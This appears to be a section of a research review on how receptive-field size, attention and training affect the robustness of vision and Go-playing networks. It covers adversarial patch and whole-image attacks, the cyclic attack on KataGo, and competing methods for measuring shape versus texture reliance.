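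Some changes that helped Wang and colleagues with corruptions were harmful here. They had kept only one activation layer in each block, which in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 cut average accuracy from 30.4% with three layers to 24.8%. A patchify stem also did worse than a convolutional stem that shrinks the grid more gradually.

Peng and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on the finished designs, which combined the new stage sizes and stem with smooth activations and channel reweighting. The improved ResNet-50 scored 44.1%, and the ordinary one 35.0%. Neither this result nor the stem comparisons show how 31×31 kernels behave under a strong attack. To find out, someone would need to repeat Chen and colleagues' ConvNeXt series, with kernels from 3×3 to 51×51, using adversarial training and AutoAttack.

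### Patches in image segmentation

Segmentation networks label every pixel, so a patch can cause errors far from where it is placed. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a 150×150 patch in the corner of each image and optimised it to make the network segment the whole image incorrectly. In one version of the attack, every object keeps its outline but is labelled as a class absent from the image.

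They measured the attack's success by how well the network's output matched the false map. For each class, the score is the area that both maps assign to it divided by the area that at least one map assigns to it. These scores are then averaged over the classes.

| Network | Attention | Match with the false map, % |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | None | 5.9 |
| ResNet-101 | None | 7.0 |
| PoolFormer | None | 9.6 |
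| Swin | Within local windows | 20.8 |
| ResNet-50 with an attention layer added | Global | 40.4 |
| ViT | Global | 74.6 |
| DeiT | Global | 79.2 |

Yuan and colleagues also plotted effective receptive fields. ConvNeXt's was fairly small, a Swin network's was moderate, and ViT's covered almost the whole image. The attack worked better on networks with wider fields. Clean accuracy does not explain this, because one Swin network and the ViT network scored nearly the same on unaltered images (49.4% and 49.7%).

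The networks differ in many other ways, but two networks help identify attention as the cause. PoolFormer is built like a transformer but averages neighbouring positions instead of using attention, and it resisted the patch. The ResNet-50 with an added attention layer is mostly convolutional, but it was far more vulnerable than the ordinary ResNet-101.

Attention gives a patch an unusual kind of influence because the weight between two positions depends on their contents. An attacker can design the patch so that distant positions give it most of their weight. Yuan and colleagues therefore limited the weight that any single position can receive to T = 0.3. They squeezed the attention scores into the range from 0 to

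log( (N − 1) × T / (1 − T) )

where N is the number of positions. Even if one position has the highest score and all the others have 0, its weight after normalisation is exactly T. In a network called SegFormer, this cut the match with the false map from 49.3% to 34.1% and lowered the clean score by only 0.15 points.

The limit leaves the theoretical receptive field unchanged, since every position can still attend to every other. The damage must therefore depend on how strongly distant parts are connected as well as how far the connections reach. The protection is incomplete because a patch covers many positions. On a grid of 1,024 positions, a patch covering 100 could still take up to 98% of the attention weight.

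### Patches in optical flow

Optical flow networks estimate how far each pixel moves between two video frames. Their error is the average distance between the estimated and true movements. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) studied why a patch covering 2.1% of the frame raised the error of the FlowNetC network from 11.5 to 52.7 pixels. The same attack raised the error of RAFT, a newer network, only from 5.9 to 8.5 pixels.

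FlowNetC computes features for small regions of both frames, then uses a correlation layer to find matching regions. Each feature has a receptive field only 31 pixels wide. If a region contains only regular stripes, it matches many places equally well, so its movement is ambiguous. This is the aperture problem, which also occurs when you look at moving stripes through a small hole. Later layers then spread the false matches to the surrounding area.

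Several experiments support this explanation. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced the output of the correlation layer with its output for a harmless patch, the average error fell from 26.0 to 12.7. Replacing the features that bypass the layer did not help. A hand-drawn patch of black and white stripes, made without optimisation, raised FlowNetC's error to 46.1 at the worst location.

The researchers then added 3×3 layers before the correlation layer, widening its field from 31 to 103 pixels. The striped patch now raised the error only from 10.0 to 13.1. This is plausible because, in a circular patch 102 pixels across, a 31-pixel field contains only stripes at more than a third of the positions, while a 103-pixel field always includes part of the scene outside the patch.

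Part of the improvement may come from the new network's better training procedure. Among the versions with different fields, damage generally fell as the field grew, but the two with 5×5 kernels did worse than this trend, so the field was not the only influence.

Dilation widens the field by spacing out the weights instead of adding layers. At the highest setting, with weights eight positions apart, an optimised patch did almost no more harm than a patch of random noise, with errors of 23.4 and 23.3. But the error without any patch was 18.8, compared with 11.5 for the original network, probably because the gaps between weights skip fine detail that the network needs for matching. Schrodi and colleagues recommend adding depth instead.

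They also tried the reverse by giving RAFT the small-field encoder from FlowNetC and removing a separate path that supplies context. Its worst error under the striped patch rose from 8.7 to 19.1, while its error without a patch rose only from 5.9 to 6.3. Each change alone raised the worst error under the patch to about 10, so RAFT's resistance depended on both its own encoder and the context path.

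The wider field gave no such protection when the attacker could change the whole image. By changing each pixel by at most 0.02, Schrodi and colleagues could make even the robust networks output almost any chosen movement.

### Whole-image attacks on rain removal

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* that a wider field did help against whole-image attacks on networks that remove rain from photographs. One of these networks, JORDER-E, passes features through three parallel convolutions with dilations of 1, 2 and 3. The researchers removed the widest paths one at a time and measured how close the output was to the rain-free picture, in decibels, averaged over attacks with ℓ∞ limits from 1/255 to 8/255.

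With all three paths, the attacked output scored 10.91 dB. Removing the widest path lowered this to 9.32 dB, which is about 44% more squared error, and then removing the next widest lowered it to 9.19 dB. Quality on unattacked images hardly changed. On a second dataset the score dropped much less, from 12.89 to 12.60 and then 12.56 dB.

None of these versions was usefully robust. Under attack, they all produced images worse than the unprocessed rainy pictures in the first dataset, which score 12.05 dB. Yu and colleagues provide a better test with a stronger network trained with an adversarial loss. Removing its varied dilations lowered its score under attack from 24.46 to 22.08 dB on the first dataset and from 22.82 to 22.05 dB on the second. The loss of quality therefore also occurs in a defended network. However, removing paths may reduce a network's capacity as well as its field, and 20-step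 projected gradient descent is a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

### How a wide field can both limit and spread damage

A wider field brings in evidence from outside the patch, but it also lets the patch affect predictions at more distant positions. Because it has both effects, the results for segmentation and optical flow can differ without contradicting each other.

A simple model includes both effects. Suppose a unit takes a weighted average over its field, in which each clean position contributes +1 towards the right answer and each position in the patch contributes −M. If the patch has a share w of the total weight, the answer is right when

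w < 1 / (1 + M)

Widening the field can correct a unit in the middle of a large patch by lowering w, because with a narrow field that unit has w = 1 and is always wrong. A unit far from the patch starts with w = 0 and is always right, so widening its field can only raise w. If the weights are equal across the whole image, a patch covering 2.1% of it has w = 0.021, and the answer stays right until M exceeds about 46. With attention, the attacker can also increase w.

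The benefit of a wider field should be clearest in optical flow, because FlowNetC's errors begin with ambiguous matches inside the patch, and a wider field adds evidence from outside it. In segmentation, a wider field should do harm, because most pixels lie far from the patch and don't need information from it. Both effects may occur in FlowNetC, where a narrow field creates the false matches and later layers with wider fields spread them.

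In classification, a wide field should help if the network has learned to use the uncovered parts of the image. The large effect of CutMix is consistent with this. Yuan and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why local attention made classifiers less robust to whole-image attacks in earlier work, but they did not test that explanation.

Rain removal is a separate case because an attack on every pixel leaves no clean region to supply evidence. A wider field might make the output less sensitive by averaging over more pixels, or its extra paths might only add capacity.

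The account of segmentation is still partly conjecture, because the comparisons that support it change both the architecture and the field. A better experiment would train versions of one segmentation network with different kernel sizes and record errors by distance from the patch. If the account is right, larger kernels should reduce errors inside and near the patch and increase them farther away.

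## Whether a network with a wider field relies on larger features

A wide receptive field lets a network use large structures but does not force it to. If small cues give the right answer on nearly every training example, widening the field may do little to prevent failures caused by fragile local cues.

Photographs are a poor test of whether a network with a wider field relies on larger features, because their large and small cues usually indicate the same class. The board game Go is a cleaner test because a single large structure can decide the game.

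### The cyclic attack on Go programs

Two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when these attacks began, learned by playing against itself (self-play). A convolutional network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores the positions that could follow. Visits measure the amount of search per move.

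In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though amateurs can beat the attacker. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them, whereas a human would capture the small group inside. The attack also works on other Go programs, and human experts can carry it out without a computer.

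David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe. A 3×3 layer passes information only between neighbouring points. The network could count liberties by adding each stone's liberties to the count from one side and passing the total to the next stone. This works for a chain or a branching group, but in a ring the count can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so a group in danger looks safe.

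The network handles small rings correctly because a few layers can cover them and they are common in training. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated rule. He also found that KataGo's errors disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group remained surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring causes the errors, but not that double counting is the reason.

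The KataGo network under attack had 40 blocks. With two 3×3 layers in each, its theoretical receptive field would be about 160 points wide, enough to cover the whole 19×19 board from any point. Wu's explanation therefore concerns the rule the network learned, not how much of the board could affect its output.

### A Go program with a vision transformer

If convolution leads networks to learn a local rule, attention might avoid the problem, because a single attention layer can connect any two points on the board. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a 16-layer vision transformer trained from scratch by self-play. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, the transformer plays as well as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

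The transformer had the same weakness. The fine-tuned cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games, even though the transformer used 65,536 visits per move and the attacker only 600. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. This rate is low, but a player this weak should almost never beat a professional-level program. The transformer also misjudged rings on 11×11 boards, so the failure does not require a ring that spans a full-sized board.

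These results show that convolution is not a necessary cause, and that access to the whole board is not enough to make a network learn to judge large rings correctly.

Convolution may still make the weakness worse. KataGo lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, but it was trained with almost 40 times as much computation as the transformer, so the loss rates are not a fair comparison of the two designs' robustness. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve the problem.

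They suspect that self-play causes the error. A program that only plays opponents with its own blind spots may never lose a game because of a ring, so nothing corrects the error. This fits the part of Wu's explanation about the rarity of large rings, which applies to transformers as much as to convolutional networks.

The rarity of such rings in training does not seem to be the whole problem, because adding examples did not solve it. From December 2022, KataGo's training started a small share of self-play games from positions with these rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned a new attacker that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

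They also alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, still won 81% of games at 512 visits. It again used a ring, which differed from earlier ones in ways that hardly matter to a human player. The defender had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning a general rule.

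### Networks that mix convolution and attention

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found more encouraging results with ResTNet, which alternates between convolutional residual blocks and transformer blocks. They first trained six-block networks by self-play on a 9×9 board and tested each in 2,000 games against four KataGo networks. In the table, R stands for a residual block and T for a transformer block.

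| Order of blocks | Games won, % |
|---|---|
| RRRRRR | 54.6 |
| TTTTTT | 39.9 |
| TRRRRT | 43.9 |
| RTRRRT | 54.4 |
| RRTRRT | 60.8 |
| RRRTRT | 49.1 |

The last four networks have the same number of each type of block, and all can connect any two points on the board, yet their results differ by up to 17 points. The margin of error, about 2 points, accounts for chance in the games but not in training. Even the purely residual network has a theoretical field about 25 board points wide, enough to cover the board. Playing strength therefore seems to depend on how a network combines local and global information, not just on its reach.

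Ju and colleagues compared a network of ten residual blocks with one of seven residual and three transformer blocks on the 19×19 board. Both networks learned from the same million human games. On 24 games supplied by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, the attack probability was 70.4% for the residual network and 23.9% for the mixed network. The mixed network also raised accuracy from 59.2% to 80.0% on ladders, which are long zigzag chases whose outcome can depend on a stone on the far side of the board.

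Because the training games were the same, this is fairly good evidence that attention helped the network use large patterns. The benefit may be smaller in a deeper network. Under the equal-weight formula, the effective receptive field has a standard deviation of 3.7 points for ten residual blocks and about 7 for 40. Attention may therefore have provided reach that KataGo's larger network already had.

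The 24 games are also a weak test of security, because they came from an attacker trained against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues' transformer rarely lost to that attacker either, until they fine-tuned the attacker. A convincing test would require training a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo added support for transformers in 2026, so researchers could also repeat the attack on much stronger transformer programs.

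### ERF size and accuracy in image classifiers

In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) tested whether image classifiers with a wide effective receptive field (ERF) also have high accuracy. They computed the ERF of nine ImageNet-trained networks at the centre of the last convolutional grid and fitted a bell curve to each ERF. The table gives each curve's standard deviation, averaged over the two directions, for 224-pixel images. ResNeXt splits its convolutions into parallel groups.

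| Network | Clean accuracy | Theoretical field, pixels | ERF standard deviation, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 435 | 75 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 899 | 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 427 | 64 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 971 | 60 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 | 427 | 69 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 1451 | 60 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 427 | 60 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 78.8 | 971 | 58 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3 | 971 | 77 |

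ERF width and accuracy show no consistent trend. Their correlation is about −0.5 across all nine networks but about +0.2 without ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and the second least accurate network has the widest ERF. The ERF also stops growing with depth from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, contrary to the square-root law of Luo and colleagues. Skip connections may explain this.

Training also changes ERF width. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on Caltech-101, a smaller set of photographs, ResNet-34's ERF narrowed from 97 to 80 pixels. ERF width still did not track accuracy.

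The nine networks show that ERF width is a poor way to rank different architectures by clean accuracy. This does not contradict the ConvNeXt experiments, in which larger kernels raised accuracy within one design. The nine networks also differ in depth, width and block structure, any of which could hide a modest effect of ERF width. Kim and colleagues did not test robustness.

In ResNet-50, the part of the effective receptive field within one standard deviation of its centre is about 127 pixels wide, more than half the width of the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 can therefore use large outlines, but when shape and texture conflict, it classifies images by texture about four times out of five.

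### Why ordinary training favours texture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn than texture. They used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The preference for texture therefore seems to come from training on ImageNet rather than an inability to learn shape.

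One cause of networks' reliance on texture is random cropping, a standard training step that shows the network only part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A small crop often cuts off the object's outline but keeps its texture. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Hermann and colleagues then kept random cropping and altered the training images in other ways. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

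| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Three times as many epochs | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Shape bias rose by 43 points with no change to the kernels. It varied much less across architectures with ordinary training, from 11.2% for VGG-16 to 28.2% for AlexNet.

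The training task also affected shape bias. When the networks learned to detect how an image had been rotated, instead of naming its contents, shape bias rose by 10 points in ResNet-50 and 17 in AlexNet. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.9% to 37.0%. But ordinary classification with the same image alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's gain.

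Hermann and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, against 23.2% for the ordinary version. Each attention layer covered a window only seven positions wide, though, so the comparison tests the effect of replacing convolution with attention, not the effect of a global field.

Their most direct evidence that networks can carry shape information without using it comes from the hidden layers. They froze trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to the activations for pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. At ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%, against 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet, shape was easier to recover than texture. Accuracy on shape fell in the layers closer to the output. The classifier may have recognised some shapes from short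 pieces of outline, so these results do not prove that the networks represent whole objects.

### What adversarially trained networks respond to

Adversarial training does not change a network's theoretical receptive field, so it can test whether training alone makes a network respond to larger structures. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50. Images generated to strongly activate particular filters contained larger patterns for the adversarially trained networks. Maps of the pixels that affected the output also showed less response to fine texture, such as a dog's hair, in these networks. The maps came from guided backpropagation, which other researchers have criticised for depending too little on what the network has learned.

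Tests on altered images give firmer evidence. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes fine detail but preserves strong edges. After repeated filtering, the adversarially trained networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones. On Stylized-ImageNet, adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 6.9% to 11.1%, even though its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 75.8% to 71.5%.

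Under Gaussian blur, however, the ordinary networks kept their lead. Blur also removes fine detail, but it weakens strong edges, so the adversarially trained networks may rely on sharp outlines more than on large structures in general. Itazuri and colleagues trained them against a weak, single-step attack, which may have limited how much the training changed them.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used a stronger seven-step attack in training in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. Adversarial training raised shape bias from about 25% to 67%, averaged over AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They also altered ImageNet photographs that both the ordinary and the adversarially trained versions of a network had classified correctly. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary training, then with adversarial training.

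| Altered images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces scrambled | 34.6 → 16.9 | 49.7 → 31.2 | 58.0 → 34.5 |
| Stylized | 6.3 → 9.1 | 13.7 → 12.5 | 10.7 → 15.6 |
| Pure black and white | 20.1 → 35.3 | 43.5 → 44.6 | 17.0 → 53.9 |
| Silhouettes | 7.7 → 9.3 | 10.2 → 24.1 | 4.0 → 22.3 |
| ImageNet-C corruptions | 35.1 → 44.9 | 58.3 → 38.8 | 56.9 → 48.8 |

Scrambling cuts a photograph into a grid and shuffles the pieces, which destroys the overall layout but keeps the texture within each piece. The adversarially trained networks lost much more accuracy on these images, as expected if they rely on larger structures. They may also have been less certain about the unscrambled photographs, but that would not explain why they did better on silhouettes. Only AlexNet also improved on common corruptions.

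Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen found fewer hidden units that detect whole objects after adversarial training, although one might expect more. They gave each channel the label whose human-annotated regions best matched the regions where the channel was active. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training roughly doubled the number of colour detectors and increased texture detectors by 34%, but reduced object detectors by 20% and detectors of object parts by 26%. After adversarial training, AlexNet had 30 fewer channels for dogs and 40 more for sky.

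The researchers switched off these channels one at a time to see how the networks used them. In ordinary AlexNet, texture channels affected decisions based on texture almost twice as often as decisions based on shape, but in the adversarially trained version they affected both about equally. For example, a channel labelled "spiralled" can help a network recognise the round outline of a clock. The networks seem to recognise shapes by combining simple patterns, so they may not need more units that detect whole objects. This is compatible with the larger patterns that Itazuri and colleagues saw, because a large pattern, such as a patch of sky, can still be simple.

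Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen also suggest that smoother filters block fine noise. The filters became smoother in AlexNet and GoogLeNet but slightly rougher on average in ResNet-50, so smoothness cannot be the general explanation. The shift towards simpler hidden units was more consistent, and also appeared in the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained only on stylized images. Fine-tuning that network on ordinary photographs brought back its texture bias and many of its object detectors.

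## Whether feature reliance can be measured

Most of the evidence that training can shift a network's reliance from texture to shape comes from one score, shape bias. Since 2025, two research groups have argued that this score does not accurately measure what networks rely on, and each has proposed a replacement. The three methods often give conflicting results for the same network.

### The cue-conflict test

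Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and edge drawings, which networks recognised far less often than people did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they may have failed because these images were unfamiliar, not because the texture was missing. Cue-conflict images reduce this problem because they look more like photographs. Each combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

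The researchers built and scored the test in four steps:

1. They chose 16 everyday categories, including cat, car, clock and bottle. For each category they collected ten photographs of an object on a white background and three texture pictures, such as a close-up of skin or a crowd of bottles. They kept only pictures that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly.
2. They merged photographs with texture pictures by style transfer. This method adjusts an image's pixels until a trained network's activations resemble those for the photograph, which preserves the layout, while the correlations between channels resemble those for the texture picture. The correlations are computed over all positions, so they carry a surface pattern but not its arrangement.
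3. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these the two categories are the same, so they left those images out of the score.
4. They grouped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes into the 16 categories. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

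shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 0.96, compared with 0.43 for AlexNet, 0.31 for GoogLeNet, 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.17 for VGG-16. Ten other people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shape and pick the texture.

### Why the ratio can mislead

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a ratio doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gives the shape answer on 8% of images and the texture answer on 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, the same as a network that gives them on 80% and 20%, although the second network recognises ten times as many images.

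Changes in the ratio are just as ambiguous. Suppose a network gives the shape answer on 10% of images and the texture answer on 40%, for a shape bias of 0.2. If damage to the network cuts its texture answers to 10%, its shape bias rises to 0.5, even though it recognises no more shapes than before. Kim, Lee and colleagues saw this pattern when they stored ResNet weights with fewer and fewer bits. Accuracy fell and the networks became worse at recognising both cues, but their shape bias rose.

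The usual scoring also ignores every class outside the 16 categories. If a network's top prediction is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". When all 1,000 classes were counted, the top predictions of ordinary convolutional networks matched the shape on only 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. On most images, then, shape bias is based on a class the network would not normally have predicted.

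In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the style-transfer images used in the test. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which favours the texture class in a network that adds up local evidence. The textures also carry colour and pieces of outline. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

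An early control experiment supports the point about the background. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks showed less texture bias. But the researchers considered these images harder to interpret because shape and texture were less clearly separated.

### Removing one cue at a time

A network might follow texture in a conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, yet depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one cue at a time and recorded how much of its accuracy each network kept:

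- Shape. Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid and rearranges the pieces. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall outline, or global shape. A 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the parts of the object, or local shape.
- Texture. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- Colour. Greyscale conversion removes it.

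These transformations were checked with a texture score, based on local variation in brightness and energy at high spatial frequencies, and a shape score, based on how closely edges and brightness gradients matched the original. On 800 ImageNet photographs, the bilateral filter preserved 52% of the texture score and 80% of the shape score. Shuffling a 6×6 grid preserved all of the texture score and 18% of the shape score.

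The main experiment used 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories. Twenty people took the same test and chose from written class names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy after suppression as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
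| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and more epochs, more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when local shape was removed from the images. EfficientNet also had an elaborate training recipe but kept only 24%, so such training did not help every design.

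These figures count a prediction as correct only if the network gives the category a probability above 0.5, which penalises networks with low confidence. When the researchers took the most probable category instead, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, close to the human figure. The ranking of the networks stayed the same.

The pattern also held across most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with an ordinary ResNet-50 relying more on local shape for 88% of them. Averaged over all the classes, the model kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. It relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including corn, zebra and spider's web.

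### Photographs, medical images and remote sensing

Burgert and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50s trained on five datasets from each of three fields. The networks trained on ordinary photographs again depended most on local shape. When they suppressed two cues at once, these networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and recognised almost nothing with only colour.

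Networks for medical images depended more on colour, which helps to identify skin lesions and stained tissue. The results varied between datasets, and the chest X-rays had no colour to remove. Networks for remote sensing, which classify land seen from above, depended most on texture and also lost accuracy without colour. Texture is informative in these images because fields and residential areas look like repeated patterns.

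The networks in these comparisons share an architecture, so the difference must come mostly from the data. Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones changed the results somewhat, but not the broad pattern. Making a network rely on shape might therefore discard useful information in remote sensing or medicine.

### Whether suppression measures reliance or robustness

When a cue is suppressed in an image, a network can lose accuracy because it relied on that cue or because the altered image is unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem with cue-conflict images. Patch shuffling adds straight seams that no photograph contains, and smoothing is similar to the blur in ImageNet-C.

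Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the seams in a shuffled image by drawing its grid lines over the unshuffled original.

| Network, 8×8 grid | Accuracy with lines only | Accuracy with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 54 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55 | 34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91 | 35 |

Shuffling lowers accuracy more than the lines do, so the seams cannot explain all of the loss. But thin lines alone nearly halved the accuracy of both ResNet-50s, even though the object remained almost completely visible. On a 4×4 grid, the modern ResNet-50 scored 87% with lines and 84% with shuffling, so unfamiliar lines could account for most of its small loss. Its training also included CutMix, so it had seen similar seams before. The researchers acknowledge that such overlap between training and testing may affect the results.

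Shuffling also disturbs texture more than their check suggests. In a 37-pixel piece, a 33-pixel square avoids every seam at only about 2% of positions, and a 9-pixel square at about 61%, so a unit that responds to coarse texture will usually have a seam in its input. The texture scores could not reflect this because the researchers capped them at the original image's value. A score of 100% shows that shuffling removed no variation or high-frequency energy, but not that it left the texture unchanged.

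Across the 12 networks in the study, those that kept more accuracy without texture also tended to keep more without local shape, with a correlation of about +0.78. If networks differed mainly in which cue they relied on, this correlation should be negative. Modern training also improved ResNet-50 under all four kinds of suppression. The simplest explanation is that some networks tolerate altered images better in general.

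Measuring reliance by suppressing a feature therefore confounds reliance with robustness. A network that keeps its accuracy after smoothing gets a low score for texture reliance, but it is also by definition robust to smoothing. Using that score to explain why the network is robust to blur would be partly circular.

### Matching the amount of damage

The two suppressions also differ in strength. The bilateral filter left about half of the measured texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the measured shape. A network that relied equally on both cues might lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removes more.

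Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare the cues at equal levels of damage. They described each image by fixed measurements of its detail at several scales, then found the directions that best separated the 16 categories on clean images. Separability is the scatter between the category averages divided by the scatter within categories, and the damage done by a transformation is

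1 − (separability of altered images / separability of clean images)

If separability falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks in the study kept less accuracy under Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, than under a grid distortion that bends the image smoothly. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

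Matching the damage may not be the main reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur and shuffling with distortion. Gaussian blur weakens edges more than a bilateral filter does, and distorting an image leaves its parts more intact than shuffling does. Four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion even when each was tested at a single setting, without matching the damage. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion.

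They fitted their damage measure, in up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 clean images that served as the reference, so it probably overstates how separable those images were. Some of the measured damage may reflect only how far the altered images moved from the ones used for fitting. The equal-damage comparison addresses a fault in the earlier test, but it does not settle which cue matters more.

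### REFINED-BIAS

In March 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues introduced REFINED-BIAS, which shows each cue on its own instead of mixing or removing cues. They criticise cue-conflict images for unclear and unequal cues, and the suppression test for not fully accounting for fine texture. Their objection that the suppression test relies on ratios is less convincing, because Burgert and colleagues report shape and texture separately and divide only by clean accuracy.

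REFINED-BIAS has 6,000 images, 300 from each of 20 groups of ImageNet classes. Ten groups have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. For a shape image, the method separates the object from its background, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them without leaving a visible grid. People then removed the low-quality images.

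In place of a ratio of correct answers, the test uses the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes:

sensitivity = average of 1 / rank

Averaging the reciprocals of ranks 1, 2 and 100 on three images gives (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity are calculated from separate images, so a network can score high on both or low on both.

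People found these images much clearer than cue-conflict images. The table compares the two sets, based on responses from 66 participants for REFINED-BIAS and 22 for cue conflict. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between people, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Images and cue | Human accuracy, % | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| REFINED-BIAS, shape | 99 | 0.98 |
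| REFINED-BIAS, texture | 87 | 0.80 |
| Cue conflict, shape | 78 | 0.73 |
| Cue conflict, texture | 42 | 0.29 |

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet were far more accurate on these images than on cue-conflict images, identifying 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. But the shape images, white contours on black, are still unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, so shape sensitivity partly measures how well a network recognizes line drawings.

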